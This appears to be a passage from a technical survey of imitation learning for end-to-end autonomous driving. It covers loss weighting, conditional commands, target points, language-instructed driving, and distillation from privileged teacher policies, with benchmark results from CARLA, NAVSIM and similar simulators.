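Because most recorded driving is routine, a network trained with equal weights wᵢ can reach a low average loss by copying straight, steady driving precisely, even if it copies the rest poorly. *A Survey of End-to-End Driving* (Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues, 2020) lists the usual remedies, which are to repeat rare examples, drop some common ones, or change the weights.

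One method they describe divides the steering range into bins and sets

wᵢ = (width of the bin) / (number of examples in the bin).

If 9,000 frames of nearly straight driving fall in a bin 0.1 wide and 50 frames of sharp turns fall in a bin 0.5 wide, each sharp-turn frame counts 900 times as much as a straight one, and the 50 together count five times as much as the 9,000. The method also balanced by speed within each steering bin, and reportedly needed no artificial images. The risk is that a mislabelled sharp-turn frame also has 900 times the influence of a straight one.

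Pomerleau had dealt with both problems when training ALVINN during a drive. A long straight stretch could make the network forget how to take bends, so the software kept a store of 200 images. Each new camera image and its 14 shifted copies replaced the ten stored images on which the network made the smallest errors and five others chosen at random. The random replacements kept examples of bad human steering from accumulating. Bojarski and colleagues took a simpler approach with DAVE-2, keeping only lane-following frames, using 10 per second because neighbouring frames are nearly identical, and including extra frames from curves.

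### Training and choosing a checkpoint

Training goes through the data in small batches. For each batch, backpropagation calculates how each weight affects the loss, and the training program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the loss. One pass through all the data is an epoch. PilotNet took about two weeks to train on millions of frames.

Developers save copies of the network during training, called checkpoints, and must choose which to use. The last one doesn't necessarily drive best. When Machado and Antonelo trained policies without a route for 700 epochs, the squared-error policy drove farthest in the training town at epoch 60 and Diffusion-2BC at epoch 330.

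The PilotNet team tested the network's driving after every epoch in a simulator that replayed recorded video, shifting each image to match where the policy had steered. The simulator counted a failure whenever a wheel touched the lane boundary. In 2019, scores in the simulator kept rising while driving on real roads became less stable. Shifting an image distorts anything that stands above the ground, such as poles and trees. The training images had the same distortions, and the network had learned to use them to follow the path of the original human driver.

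To measure the effect, the team recorded the same highway twice, first with the driver close to the left edge of the lane and then close to the right. A policy that relies on the road should stay in the centre in both replays. Networks trained on human paths often reproduced more than half of the driver's offset. When the team instead trained networks to follow the lane centre, which human labellers had marked, they reproduced less than 5% of it. The improved policy was therefore copying a labelled line that the recorded drivers had only roughly followed. By mid-2020, the best version averaged about 500 kilometres of highway between human takeovers, up from about 10 in early versions.

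### Cloning as the first stage

Developers usually clone a policy before refining it because a policy that can already drive produces attempts worth comparing or scoring, whereas one with random weights would mostly crash. Yang and colleagues point out that later training often includes a penalty for moving too far from the cloned policy. The penalty protects the skills learned through cloning, but presumably also some of the bad habits.

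Many recent systems are vision-language-action models, which learn from images and text before they learn to produce actions. The base model of *Alpamayo-R1* had already learned from 3.7 million questions and answers about images and video. It then learned by imitation, first to predict recorded driving paths and then to write explanations of driving decisions. Reinforcement learning was the final stage.

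In such a model, two cloning losses can use the same recorded path. One trains the language model to predict the path as tokens, and the other trains a smaller decoder to produce the path by flow matching from the language model's internal features. Some developers stop the decoder's loss from changing the language model because they fear it would damage abilities the model already has. *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?* (Hancock, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested this choice with and without the token loss, on 827 simulated scenes.

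| Share of the route completed | With token loss | Without token loss |
|---|---|---|
| Decoder's loss changes only the decoder | 0.600 | 0.425 |
| Decoder's loss also changes the language model | 0.703 | 0.601 |

The model whose language part received no cloning loss performed worst. Training on tokens helped even though the tested models never generated them while driving, so the benefit came entirely from the features the language part learned from them. With the token loss on, backpropagating the decoder's loss into the language part made little difference to open-loop error but increased closed-loop progress by 17%.

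Hancock and colleagues trained each version only once, so small differences mean little. The gain also disappeared when they trained the language model with tokens first and added the decoder later. More progress didn't always mean safer driving, since letting the decoder's loss reach the language model led to more at-fault collisions in these versions.

### What the loss cannot express

A loss based on distance assigns the same penalty to equal departures on either side of the expert's path, so a dangerous path can have a lower loss than a safe one. Suppose an expert passes a parked van with 40 centimetres to spare. A path 45 centimetres closer to the van hits it, but has a lower loss than a safe path 50 centimetres farther from it.

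Changing the weight wᵢ doesn't help, because it multiplies the loss of every path at that moment by the same amount. Mixtures, tokens and diffusion can represent more than one good path, but their losses still depend only on what the expert did. *Alpamayo-R1* describes imitation as a stand-in for the real goal, which is to satisfy whatever aims led the expert to drive that way. A developer can add a penalty for any path that overlaps the van, but has to choose how large it should be compared with half a metre of displacement, because the demonstrations don't specify this.

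## Adding commands with conditional imitation learning

A cloned policy can learn to turn left, turn right and go straight without letting its passenger choose between them, because the camera images it learned from don't show where the expert was heading. Codevilla, Müller and colleagues (2017) pointed out in *End-to-end Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning* that even a policy that had learned to turn and avoid collisions would "wander the streets, making arbitrary decisions at intersections".

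They write the expert's action as a = E(o, h), where o is the observation and h is everything in the driver's mind that affects the action, such as her destination. Plain behavioural cloning gives the policy only o. Conditional imitation learning adds a command c, which is a rough summary of h:

θ* = argmin_θ Σᵢ L(π_θ(oᵢ, cᵢ), aᵢ).

Codevilla and colleagues used one command for following the road and three for the next junction: turn left, go straight or turn right. During recording, the driver pressed a button to give the command as soon as her intention was clear, much as she would use an indicator. When the policy drives, a passenger or a navigation program gives the command.

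### One more input, or one branch per command

Both designs start with a network that converts a 200-by-88-pixel camera image into a list of features, and a smaller network that does the same for the car's speed.

The command-input design represents the command as a list of four numbers, with a one in the position for the current command and zeros elsewhere. A third network turns this list into features. The program joins the features from all three networks, and a control network converts them into steering and acceleration.

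The branched design has a separate control network, or branch, for each command. Every branch receives the same image and speed features, and the command acts as a switch that selects which branch drives:

π_θ(o, cᵏ) = Aᵏ(J(o)),

where J(o) stands for the shared features and Aᵏ for the branch belonging to command k. A recorded right turn adjusts only the right-turn branch and the shared layers, so that branch never has to reconcile right turns with left ones. The drawbacks are that each branch learns from only part of the data and that the commands must come from a short, fixed list. Codevilla and colleagues filled each training batch with equal numbers of examples for every command, so ordinary road following couldn't dominate.

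### Tests in a simulator and on a model truck

The training data for the simulator tests came from two hours of human driving in one CARLA town. The driver ignored traffic lights and stop signs. Each policy attempted 50 trips in that town and in a new one, between points at least a kilometre apart. A route planner issued the commands, and a trip succeeded if the car arrived within a time limit. One comparison policy received no command, and another received an arrow pointing to the destination at every moment.

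| Policy | Trips completed, training town | Trips completed, new town | Km per infraction, training town | Km per infraction, new town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No command | 20% | 26% | 5.76 | 0.89 |
| Arrow to destination | 24% | 30% | 1.87 | 1.22 |
| Command input | 78% | 52% | 3.97 | 1.30 |
| Branched | 88% | 64% | 2.34 | 1.18 |

In the training town, the policy without commands drove farthest between infractions, because it could take the easiest way through every junction. The arrow helped surprisingly little, because it gave the exact direction of the destination but not which roads led there, and the car eventually left the road heading straight for it. With branching, the car reached more destinations than with the command-input design, but it committed more infractions per kilometre.

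The researchers also drove a one-fifth-scale truck by remote control around a residential area for two hours, then tested policies on a course with 14 junctions. The branched policy missed no junctions and needed 0.67 interventions per run, while the command-input policy missed 11.1% of junctions and needed 2.33 interventions. The command-input policy also took longer, at 4 minutes 13 seconds compared with 2 minutes 19 seconds. These are averages over three runs, so the totals were only about two interventions for the branched policy and seven for the command-input policy. Later networks, including the improved version CILRS, kept the branches.

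### Why a network may ignore its command

The command-input design doesn't force the network to use the command, and most of the training data can be fitted without it. The image alone is enough to predict the steering on an open road, or halfway through a right turn, when the camera already faces the new road. The command matters mainly at the entrance to a junction. If those moments make up 2% of the recording, a network can ignore every command and still fit the other 98% well. Even in the 2%, the driver's speed and position in the lane may already reveal the turn.

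Bad labels make the problem worse. Most driving datasets don't record commands, so developers infer them from where the car went next. *Unveiling the Surprising Efficacy of Navigation Understanding in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Hua, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows a car that continues forward through a roundabout but is labelled "turn left" because its path swings so far sideways. Another car changes lanes early for a distant turn and is labelled "go forward". A network trained on such examples learns that the command is unreliable.

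When Hua and colleagues gave random commands to Transfuser, a widely used driving network, its NAVSIM score barely changed, and removing the commands slightly improved it. NAVSIM may understate how much commands matter, since each four-second plan starts from a human driver's position and speed, which already hint at the next move. A richer input, with the road's centre line for the next 40 metres and turn-by-turn messages like those from a navigation app, raised Transfuser's score from 84.0 to 85.5. Part of this gain could be leakage, because the researchers calculated the timings in the messages from the car's recorded future path.

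### Command augmentation

Wang, Ścibior and Wood (2019) retested the earlier designs on the original CARLA data in *Safer End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Conditional Imitation Learning and Command Augmentation*. In the training town, the command-input network completed 56% of trips and the branched network completed 73%. The branched network reached 84% only with hand-written adjustments, which they found in the original code, that smoothed its turns and kept it from stopping.

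Their own model, NDID, needs neither branches nor adjustments. It adds a hidden variable z, a list of 64 numbers standing for whatever else influences the driver. To drive, the program draws z from a distribution that depends on the scene x, sets the command c, and draws an action from p(a | c, z, x). Training makes the recorded actions and commands as probable as possible by raising a lower bound on their log-probability:

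log p(a, c | x) ≥ E_q[log p(z, a, c | x) − log q(z | x, a, c)].

Here q is a helper network that guesses z from the recorded action and command, and E_q is the average over its guesses. The researchers hoped that c, not z, would capture information about direction. This worked well enough for the model to follow its commands, and NDID completed 88% of trips in the training town and 71% in the new one.

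All these models assumed that the command made sense. Told to turn where there was no side road, they drove off the road. Told to stay in lane at a T-junction, they hit the barrier at the end. Wang and colleagues therefore distinguished the command that someone issues from the command that the car executes, and created extra training examples in two ways:

- For each moment away from a junction, they added copies with "straight", "right" and "left" as the issued command, but kept "stay in lane" as the executed one.
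- For each recorded turn, they added a copy in which the issued command was "stay in lane" and the executed command was the turn the driver made.

The images and actions stayed the same. The resulting model, CANDID, learned to use the scene and the issued command to work out what it should execute. When the researchers randomly changed 10% of commands, it still completed 83% of trips in the training town and 65% in the new one. None of the other models exceeded 19%.

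This safety is narrow because the simulated streets had no other traffic, so the only bad commands were those that didn't fit the road. The relabelling also treats every turn outside a junction as a mistake, so a policy trained this way would presumably not pull into a driveway when commanded to.

### Target points

A short list of commands can't describe every junction. *DriveVLA-W0* (2025) reports a failure in which a model received the command "go straight" where the road split into a Y, and planned a path into the fork between the two branches. A target point avoids this problem because its coordinates lie on one of the branches.

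Target points also make policies look better at driving than they are. In *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Models*, Jaeger, Chitta and Geiger (2023) found that nearly all the leading systems in the CARLA simulator had learned to recover from sideways drift by steering towards the target point, and that this was critical to their progress there. Suppose a car has drifted half a metre left of the middle of its lane, and the next point is in the middle of the lane 20 metres ahead. Turning about 1.4 degrees right, towards the point, will bring the car back even if the policy can't tell where the lane is. Steering towards each new point removes the error that has built up since the last one. A policy that receives only the command "follow the road" gets no such correction, so its drift can grow.

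The same habit is dangerous when the straight line to the point isn't safe. If the next point lies around a corner, the policy may cut across the opposing lane. *LEAD* describes a policy that steered aggressively at points in a neighbouring lane, ignoring hazards in between, and did the same when a point lay inside a static obstacle. Changes to the network and a richer route input weakened the habit, but the car then strayed from its route more often, which suggests that steering towards the points had been masking its tendency to drift.

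Driving models can fail to complete a turn even with good navigation. In *LaWanle*, Gao, Gao and colleagues (2026) tested six released driving models in simulations reconstructed from real recordings. The models completed 36% of turns on average, although the four with NAVSIM scores had successfully planned 86–95% of the turns in that benchmark. Late commands and inaccurate routes did not explain the failures. Slightly correcting the direction of each plan fixed about half of the failed turns the researchers examined, so the problem in those cases was carrying out the turn.

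### Instructions in ordinary language

Vision-language-action models can accept a sentence such as "change to the left lane" in place of a fixed command. A car that turns left when told to might have turned left anyway, so *Language2Drive* (You, Fan and colleagues, 2026) ran each scene twice from the same starting conditions, with two feasible but incompatible instructions. A policy that always turns left would pass half of a balanced set of left-or-straight tests, but it would pass none of the pairs, which require following both instructions.

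The CARLA test had 64 pairs of opposite instructions, each pair in three wordings, for tasks ranging from simple turns to parking in a named space. None of the six main systems completed more than 1.04% of pairs. For 93.2% of the successful runs, the matching run with the opposite instruction failed.

That last figure is less damning than it sounds, partly because the best systems completed only 8–12% of individual instructions. If a system succeeds 8% of the time and its successes are unrelated, about 92% of those successes will lack a counterpart by chance alone. The criteria were also strict. Under looser criteria, SimLingo, a model trained in CARLA to follow instructions, completed 36% of pairs.

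Other results are harder to dismiss. LMDrive, an earlier language-guided model, completed 14 requests in all three wordings but never completed the opposite request. A study by You and colleagues tested four models on real recordings from Waymo's dataset. Across 441 pairs, the reference paths for the two instructions differed by an average of 3.96 metres, but the models' predicted paths differed by only 0.18 to 0.36 metres, so changing the instruction hardly changed the plan.

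### Unsafe instructions

A policy that ignores all instructions will also ignore dangerous ones, so a test of refusal means little unless the policy is also tested on safe instructions. Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran both tests in *SafeDriveVLA*. To test obedience, they removed all traffic from CARLA and set every light to green, so that each instruction was safe to follow. SimLingo carried out more than 80% of the left and right turns it was told to make but none of the lane changes, even though its developers had reported 83% success at lane changes in an open-loop test.

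To test whether SimLingo would refuse unsafe instructions, Xie and colleagues gave it one just as a hazard appeared on each of 150 routes. One instruction was to stay in lane at 8 metres per second "ignoring other factors", with an obstacle ahead. SimLingo had 66 collisions in its normal mode and 60 with a tag in the prompt that prioritised safety. With a tag that prioritised following instructions, it had 166, an average of more than one per route.

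These failures aren't limited to language. In 300 NAVSIM scenes, Xie and colleagues also replaced the ordinary command with a turn that would cause a collision or take the car off the road. The score of one model, AutoVLA, fell from 88.2 to 70.7. Transfuser had hardly responded to random commands, so networks can fail in opposite ways on the same benchmark.

The researchers' own model, SafeDriveVLA, distinguishes issued commands from executed ones, as CANDID did. They labelled each moment of the expert's driving by whether the expert followed the instruction at once, followed it cautiously or overrode it. The model predicts this label before it plans a path. It also receives a forecast of the next 2.5 seconds that assumes the car follows the instruction strictly.

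| Version | Safe instructions followed | Collisions under unsafe instructions | Traffic violations under unsafe instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55.1% | 46 | 47 |
| With label | 59.8% | 40 | 10 |
| With label and forecast | 83.0% | 38 | 9 |

The label mainly reduced violations, while the forecast made the model follow safe instructions more often. Training the base model on five times as much data did not replace them. It made the model safer under unsafe instructions, but the share of safe instructions it followed fell from 65.3% to 55.1%. The full model still averaged one collision for every four routes, and it was worse than SimLingo at matching a requested speed.

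Refusing is also only part of a good response. You et al. tested six systems on six exploratory cases in which the instruction conflicted with safety or feasibility. LMDrive stayed safe in five cases but responded as required in only two. No system succeeded in any of the 24 trials that called for a fallback or a modified version of the request.

### Driving styles

A passenger may also care how the car drives. In *PersonaDrive*, Srewa, Iddamsetty and colleagues (2026) had 15 people drive CARLA routes three times each, under conservative, neutral and aggressive instructions. The aggressive instruction was to tailgate, cut off merging cars and go as fast as possible without crashing. They averaged 9.8 mph when told to drive conservatively, 13.2 mph on their neutral drives and 17.5 mph when told to be aggressive. Comparing the same person's drives on the same route separates style from differences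 between drivers, which is hard to do with recordings of everyday driving.

PersonaDrive keeps a separate database of demonstrations for each driving style. At every step it finds the two moments in the chosen database that best match the current scene and places their images, explanations and recorded paths in the model's prompt. The model has learned to imitate such examples and receives no style label, so switching databases changes the style without retraining.

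On Bench2Drive, the aggressive version of PersonaDrive drove 19.8% faster than the conservative one, while the driving score stayed between 87.6 and 89.6. Simply naming the style in SimLingo's prompt changed its speed by 6.2%. The human drivers' speeds differed by 79%, so PersonaDrive probably reproduces only part of the contrast, although the humans drove on other routes. Drive My Way, which learns styles through reinforcement learning, produced a slightly larger difference in speed, about 25%, but had lower driving scores in every style.

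Srewa and colleagues built these drivers mainly to make simulated traffic more varied. A passenger who chose an aggressive setting for their car would also impose that choice on everyone nearby.

### Where to go and how to get there

Commands resolve uncertainty about the destination. Without one, the distribution of expert actions at a junction is a mixture:

p(a | o) = Σ_c p(c | o) · p(a | o, c).

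Each term describes how drivers act under one command, weighted by how often they choose that command in that situation. Supplying the command selects a single term. But that term can still contain several good actions, such as passing an obstacle on either side, and a branch trained with squared error can average them.

Machado and Antonelo draw the same distinction, noting that commands help only with labelled choices. Diffusion and mixture policies can represent unlabelled choices, but they have no information about which one the passenger wants. At a junction, such a policy may commit to a valid left turn when the passenger needs to go right. A more detailed command, such as "pass on the left", can specify how to carry out a manoeuvre, provided that the demonstrations include that command and the network has learned to respond to it.

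Commands often leave the timing open too. For example, "turn left" could mean going before or after an oncoming car. Jaeger and colleagues found that policies which predict a series of timed positions often average over such possibilities. The predicted positions then lie closer together and the car slows down, which can look like deliberate caution.

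## Distilling a privileged teacher into a sensor-only student

A camera policy trained by behavioural cloning must learn both what is in an image and how to respond to it, using only the expert's actions as supervision. If the expert brakes, the recording doesn't mark which pixels showed the reason.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2019), in *Learning by Cheating*, split this problem into two stages. They first trained a teacher in CARLA whose input was a map drawn from the simulator's true state rather than images. The map covered a square 64 metres wide, with separate layers for the road, lane boundaries, vehicles, pedestrians and traffic-light colours. The teacher learned by behavioural cloning from about four hours of driving by a rule-based program. Because such a map is easy to alter, the researchers also rotated it by up to five degrees and shifted it by up to a metre, moving the target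 path to match. This gave the teacher examples of getting back on course.

They then trained a student that received the image from one forward-facing camera, the car's speed and a command. For each recorded moment, the training program ran the teacher on the map and adjusted the student to predict the same path, minimising the average of

‖student(image, speed) − teacher(map, speed)‖₁,

which is the sum of the absolute differences between their predicted points. Once training is over, the student drives without the teacher or the map.

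The teacher's input already shows where everything is, so the teacher can learn to drive without learning to see. The student still has to learn to see, but its targets come from a policy that already drives well. Because the teacher has a branch for each command, the student can learn from a single image how to turn left, turn right, go straight or follow the road, even though the recorded car did only one of these. Unlike a recording, the teacher can also label situations that the student reaches through its own driving.

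| Training method | Trips completed |
|---|---|
| Direct cloning of the rule-based driver | 20% |
| Teacher and student, recorded command only | 16% |
| Teacher and student, with labels on the student's own driving | 64% |
| Teacher and student, all four commands | 96% |
| Teacher and student, all four commands and labels on the student's own driving | 100% |

These figures are for a new town in new weather, without traffic. The gains came from querying the teacher on more commands and situations than the recordings contained; splitting the problem didn't help by itself. Direct cloning also did unusually badly here because its training data had no examples of returning to the lane. CILRS, a branched network trained directly on data that included such examples, completed 92% of trips under the same conditions. In dense traffic the new method had a clearer lead, 85% to 67%.

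The teacher's quality limits this approach. When Chen and colleagues repeated the dense-traffic test in a newer version of CARLA, with different graphics and pedestrian behaviour, the student completed 39% of trips, the teacher 45% and the rule-based driver 59%.

### Predicting the map instead

An alternative to distillation is to train a network to predict the teacher's map from camera images, then let the teacher drive from the predicted map. When Chen and colleagues tried this, the car completed about 31% of trips in the new town. Adding off-course examples to the training data raised this to about 64%, still far below the student's 100%. The predicted maps were good on recorded images, but even slightly unfamiliar views caused errors that made the driving network fail.

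*DriveAdapter* reports a worse result with a stronger teacher and a more advanced perception network, which used four cameras and a lidar (a laser scanner that measures distances). The teacher's driving score fell from 74.2 with the true map to 8.9 with the predicted one. The teacher had been trained only on perfect maps, so it had not learned to handle errors such as a blurred vehicle, a missing piece of lane or a traffic light of the wrong colour. To correct this, *DriveAdapter* inserts small trainable networks between the teacher's layers, which bring its internal features closer to those the true map would have produced.

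A student that predicts the path has an easier task because it can ignore details that don't affect the driving. *TerraTransfer* makes a similar argument about internal features. A teacher's network may map many sets of vehicles and lane lines to the same feature, so recovering the exact set from an image is harder than necessary.

### Actions, probabilities and features

Zhang, Liniger and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Urban Driving by Imitating a Reinforcement Learning Coach*, replaced the cloned teacher with Roach, a teacher trained by reinforcement learning. Roach learned from a similar map over 10 million simulated steps, which takes about a week on a machine with one graphics processor. A simpler version of the method had settled on standing still because that was the most rewarding behaviour it had found. The researchers therefore added a term that, for the last ten seconds before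 a failure, encouraged slowing if the run had ended in a crash or a red-light violation, and accelerating if the car had become stuck.

Because Roach is a neural network, a student can copy more than Roach's final action. In the losses below, T marks the teacher and S the student.

| What the student matches | Loss |
|---|---|
| Action a (steering and acceleration) | ‖a_T − a_S‖₁ |
| Probabilities π over actions | KL(π_T ‖ π_S) = Σ π_T(a) · log(π_T(a) / π_S(a)) |
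| Internal features j, a list of 256 numbers | λ · ‖j_T − j_S‖² |
| Predicted future reward v | λ · (v_T − v_S)² |

The second loss uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the teacher's and student's probabilities are identical and grows as they diverge. For Roach's continuous actions, an integral replaces the sum. If a teacher gives braking a probability of 51% in one scene and 99% in another, a student that copies only the most likely action gets the same label for both. Matching the probabilities preserves the difference between a nearly even choice and a clear one. The weight λ sets how much a loss counts relative to the others.

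After each student had trained for five rounds on its own labelled driving, the researchers tested it in a new town and new weather with busy traffic. A test counted as a success if the student finished without colliding or getting stuck.

| What the student copied | Success rate | Driving score |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based driver's actions | 31% | 43 |
| Roach's actions | 57% | 66 |
| Roach's action probabilities | 74% | 79 |
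| Roach's probabilities and features | 87% | 88 |
| For comparison: Roach itself | 95% | 96 |

The 26-point gain in success from switching teachers probably overstates Roach's advantage. The simulator drew puddles incorrectly in the new weather, and their reflections repeatedly made the student trained on the rule-based driver stop. The next comparison is cleaner because only the loss changed, and matching probabilities raised success by 17 points. The best student had a higher driving score than the rule-based driver, which scored 79 and often ran red lights after waiting too long at junctions.

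Matching features initially made the student worse in this test. Roach's map shows the planned route, so its features encode the next turn. The student formed its features before using the command to select one of several branches. Its features therefore couldn't represent the turn, and the loss penalised it for lacking information it had never received. The researchers replaced the branches with a single network that takes the command as an input, and feature matching then produced the best result in the table. Predicting future reward didn't help much by itself, but it sped up training when combined with feature matching.

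### A stronger teacher and a wider gap

Zhang, Huang and Ohn-Bar (2023), in *Coaching a Teachable Student*, matched three internal layers instead of one. Each position in a layer corresponds to a patch of ground in a teacher that reads a map, but to a patch of the image in a camera network. Their student therefore first rearranges its camera features into a top-down layout that lines up with the teacher's. The loss compares the two networks' features directly and again after further trainable layers, and measures how far apart their strongest features lie on the map.

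They also made difficult targets easier early in training. For the half of each batch on which the student did worst, they replaced the teacher's target with

λ · student's output + (1 − λ) · teacher's output,

and reduced λ steadily to zero. The student thus had to close only part of the gap at first.

On Longest6, a set of 36 long CARLA routes, the student's driving score was 45.2 when it matched one layer and 55.6 when it matched three. Softening the targets raised this to 58.4, compared with 73.3 for the teacher.

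This teacher owed much of its skill to two extra map layers. One predicted where other road users would be, and the other highlighted anything the car might hit if it kept its current steering and throttle. Before the softened targets were introduced, adding these layers raised the teacher's score from 52.8 to 73.3, but its student's only from 49.7 to 55.6. One likely reason is that the predictions relied on exact positions and speeds, which a student using cameras can only estimate.

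### The pedestrian behind the van

Some of the information a teacher uses isn't in the student's images. Suppose the route passes a parked van, and in 10% of cases a pedestrian is waiting behind it, about to step out. Slowing down carries a penalty of 1 for lost time and prevents a collision that would carry a penalty of 100. The teacher receives the position of every pedestrian, including hidden ones, so it slows only when someone is there, and its average penalty is 0.1.

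The student sees the same van every time. If it slows with probability q, its average cost is

q · 1 + (1 − q) · 0.1 · 100 = 10 − 9q.

| Student's behaviour | q | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Never slows | 0 | 10 |
| Slows at random in 10% of cases | 0.1 | 9.1 |
| Always slows | 1 | 1 |

The student should always slow down, and this would hold for any chance of a pedestrian above 1%. But a student that matches the teacher's probabilities learns to slow only 10% of the time, because the teacher slowed in 10% of the scenes that look like this. If it takes its most probable action, it never slows. A student trained with squared error would learn to brake at about a tenth of the necessary strength, and one trained with absolute error wouldn't brake at all.

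The loss penalises the safe policy. With cross-entropy, a student that slows 10% of the time has an average loss of 0.33, while one that slows 99% of the time has a loss of 4.15, nearly 13 times as high. More data wouldn't help, because the teacher does slow 10% of the time. Matching the teacher's features wouldn't help either, since no network can recover a pedestrian who isn't in the image. Even if the teacher labelled the student's own driving, the teacher would still slow only for pedestrians it could see.

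*Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (2020) describes the general problem, in which a student that lacks the teacher's information learns to average the teacher's actions over whatever that information might have been. In one of its examples, an agent starts in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The teacher knows which end and walks straight there. The student can't see that far, so it learns to step left or right with equal probability until an end comes into view. If each end is ten steps away and the student can see one step ahead, it takes 81 steps on average to see an end. Walking straight towards either end would take nine, but the teacher never demonstrates how to search because it already knows where the goal is.

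Real scenes are usually less extreme. A camera might show the pedestrian's feet under the van, and a bus stop nearby might make a pedestrian more likely. The student can learn from such clues, but it will still slow too rarely when they are weak.

Fixing the example requires both hiding the pedestrian from the teacher and giving the teacher a reason to be careful around parked vans. With only the first change, a teacher that reacts only to what it can see would never slow down, and both policies would have a cost of 10.

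### Limiting what the expert may use

*LEAD*, published in December 2025, made both kinds of change to PDM-Lite, a rule-based expert for CARLA. PDM-Lite had access to the exact position, speed and acceleration of every road user, so it could drive safely with very small margins. A student that copied those margins with less accurate information would drive dangerously.

The researchers first removed information that the student could not have:

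- The new expert ignores road users outside the student's camera view. What counts as visible also depends on their size, the weather and the time of day.
- It responds only to traffic lights that the cameras can see.
- It drives no faster than the posted limit or the typical speed of nearby vehicles, whichever is lower, because the student sees speed signs only occasionally.

The modified expert is also more cautious where the student would be uncertain. It brakes for visible hazards nearby even if it doesn't predict a collision, and it drives more slowly at night and in heavy rain. When it turns across oncoming traffic, it treats the approaching vehicles as larger than they are.

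The researchers then trained the same student network on the same amount of driving from each expert. On Longest6 v2, a newer version of the long-route benchmark, the student's driving score was 22.5 with the old expert's data and 34.1 with the new expert's. The comparison tests all the changes together, so it doesn't separate the effect of hiding information from the effect of extra caution. The new expert's own driving score was still 73, although it completed 93% of the average route, down from 100%. On Bench2Drive's short routes, the student gained only 1.4 points.

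### Route input, sensors and data

PDM-Lite and its successor follow a detailed route, but the student received only one target point. A small final stage of the network combined this point with a planned path, after the main network had already processed the scene. A separate output chose the speed without using the point.

The researchers removed the final stage and supplied the target point alongside the scene features. They then gave the student the previous, current and next target points, and switched to each new point sooner.

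| Version of the student | Longest6 v2 | Bench2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Original expert | 22.5 | 83.6 |
| Expert with limited information | 34.1 | 84.9 |
| Target point supplied earlier | 40.7 | 87.3 |
| Three target points | 42.1 | 89.3 |
| More data and sensors, larger image network | 62 | 95.2 |
| For comparison: the new expert itself | 73 | 96.8 |

On Longest6 v2, the gain from three points is smaller than the variation between runs, but on Bench2Drive it is not. The largest improvement came last, when the researchers increased the training data from 40 to 73 hours and gave the student three cameras, lidar and radar. A smaller version with only six cameras scored 43 on Longest6 v2, and adding lidar and radar raised this to 54. Better sensors also narrow the gap between teacher and student by letting the student see more, without limiting what the teacher sees.

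On Bench2Drive the final student is only 1.6 points behind its expert in driving score, but it finishes 86.8% of routes without an infraction, compared with 96.6% for the expert. An infraction near the end of a short route lowers the score only slightly because the car has already completed most of the distance. The 11-point gap on Longest6 v2 is probably a better measure of the difference between them.

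### A town the student had not seen

Every town in those two benchmarks also appeared in the student's training data. The researchers therefore tested the student on Town13, where 20 routes average 12.4 kilometres and each contain about 100 scripted traffic situations. They used a normalised driving score, which adjusts the infraction penalty for distance.

A student whose training data included Town13 scored 14.65. When the researchers withheld that town from training, the score fell to 4.04 and average route completion fell from 72% to 40%. PDM-Lite, a privileged driver, scored 58.5 on the same routes, far above even the student trained with Town13. The earlier student network did worse, scoring 4.94 with Town13 in its training data and 2.12 without it.

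*LEAD* trained its student only on driving that stayed close to the route, so the car has trouble returning after a large deviation. The changes to the expert took manual work, some of it specific to CARLA. It is not known whether they would help with a teacher trained by reinforcement learning or with human drivers.

The evidence for a benefit on real data is modest. The researchers added CARLA images to the training data for NAVSIM and Waymo's dataset, but used only the labels for what was in each scene. They left out the expert's driving because its style differs from the human drivers' style. The NAVSIM score rose from 85.4 to 86.4, and the rater feedback score on Waymo's dataset rose from 7.51 to 7.76.

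### A teacher that learned by self-play

The teacher in *TerraTransfer*, a June 2026 study led by the vehicle-software company Applied Intuition, learned to drive without human examples. It trained by self-play, a form of reinforcement learning in which one policy controls every car in a simulated scene and improves by driving among copies of itself. The simulator runs quickly because it represents vehicles as boxes and lanes as lines. The policy drove more than 2.4 billion simulated kilometres in 96 hours on 16 graphics processors.

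Its reward combined terms for reaching a destination, avoiding collisions, staying on the road, driving comfortably and other aims. The researchers drew many of the weights at random for each car and each run, with the collision weight ranging from 0 to 3, and included them in the policy's input. One policy so learned to drive with many different priorities, and a developer using it has to choose which ones the real car should have.

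To build the student, the researchers kept the teacher's decision-making layers unchanged and trained new layers to produce the features they need from camera images. They used 1.83 million frames, about 51 hours, from nuPlan, a set of real driving recordings. For each frame, the teacher received a reconstruction of the scene as boxes and lines, and the student learned to match the teacher's probabilities over 12 possible actions.

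A second loss compares how the two networks relate scenes to one another. For a batch of B scenes, the training program calculates the similarity between every pair, once from the student's features (Sᵢⱼ) and once from the teacher's (Tᵢⱼ). The structural loss is

(1/B²) · Σᵢⱼ (Sᵢⱼ − Tᵢⱼ)².

The student's individual features can still differ from the teacher's. The structural loss has one part for road features and one for features of other vehicles. Both use only the directions in which the teacher's features vary most, 9 of 64 for roads and 13 of 64 for vehicles. The total loss is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the action probabilities plus half the structural loss.

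The student was tested in closed loop on 88 scenarios in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets from recordings. Scores run from 0 to 1.

| Policy | Score |
|---|---|
| Self-play teacher, using boxes and lines | 0.520 |
| Student with both losses | 0.490 |
| Student matching only action probabilities | 0.319 |
| Student matching only scene structure | 0.307 |
| Best earlier camera system | 0.452 |

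The student that matched only action probabilities copied the teacher's actions more closely by the end of training than the full student did, but it drove much worse, so accurate copying was not enough. Matching the structure in all 64 directions lowered the full student's score to 0.444, perhaps because the student had to fit details of the teacher's features that matter little for driving.

The comparison with earlier systems is less certain. The researchers rewrote the time-to-collision, comfort and route-completion parts of the HUGSIM score to measure the path actually driven, so their figures aren't directly comparable with scores from the benchmark's original code. The student also did worse than the best earlier system on the most extreme scenarios, scoring 0.150 against 0.255. Cars in those scenarios may deliberately hit the tested vehicle, and some pass through one another.

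No human action served as a target, but human drivers determined which situations appeared in the nuPlan frames. The researchers also tried frames collected by taking random actions, and the student still scored 0.445, but they collected those frames in HUGSIM, the simulator used for the test, so this result doesn't show how well random data from elsewhere would work.

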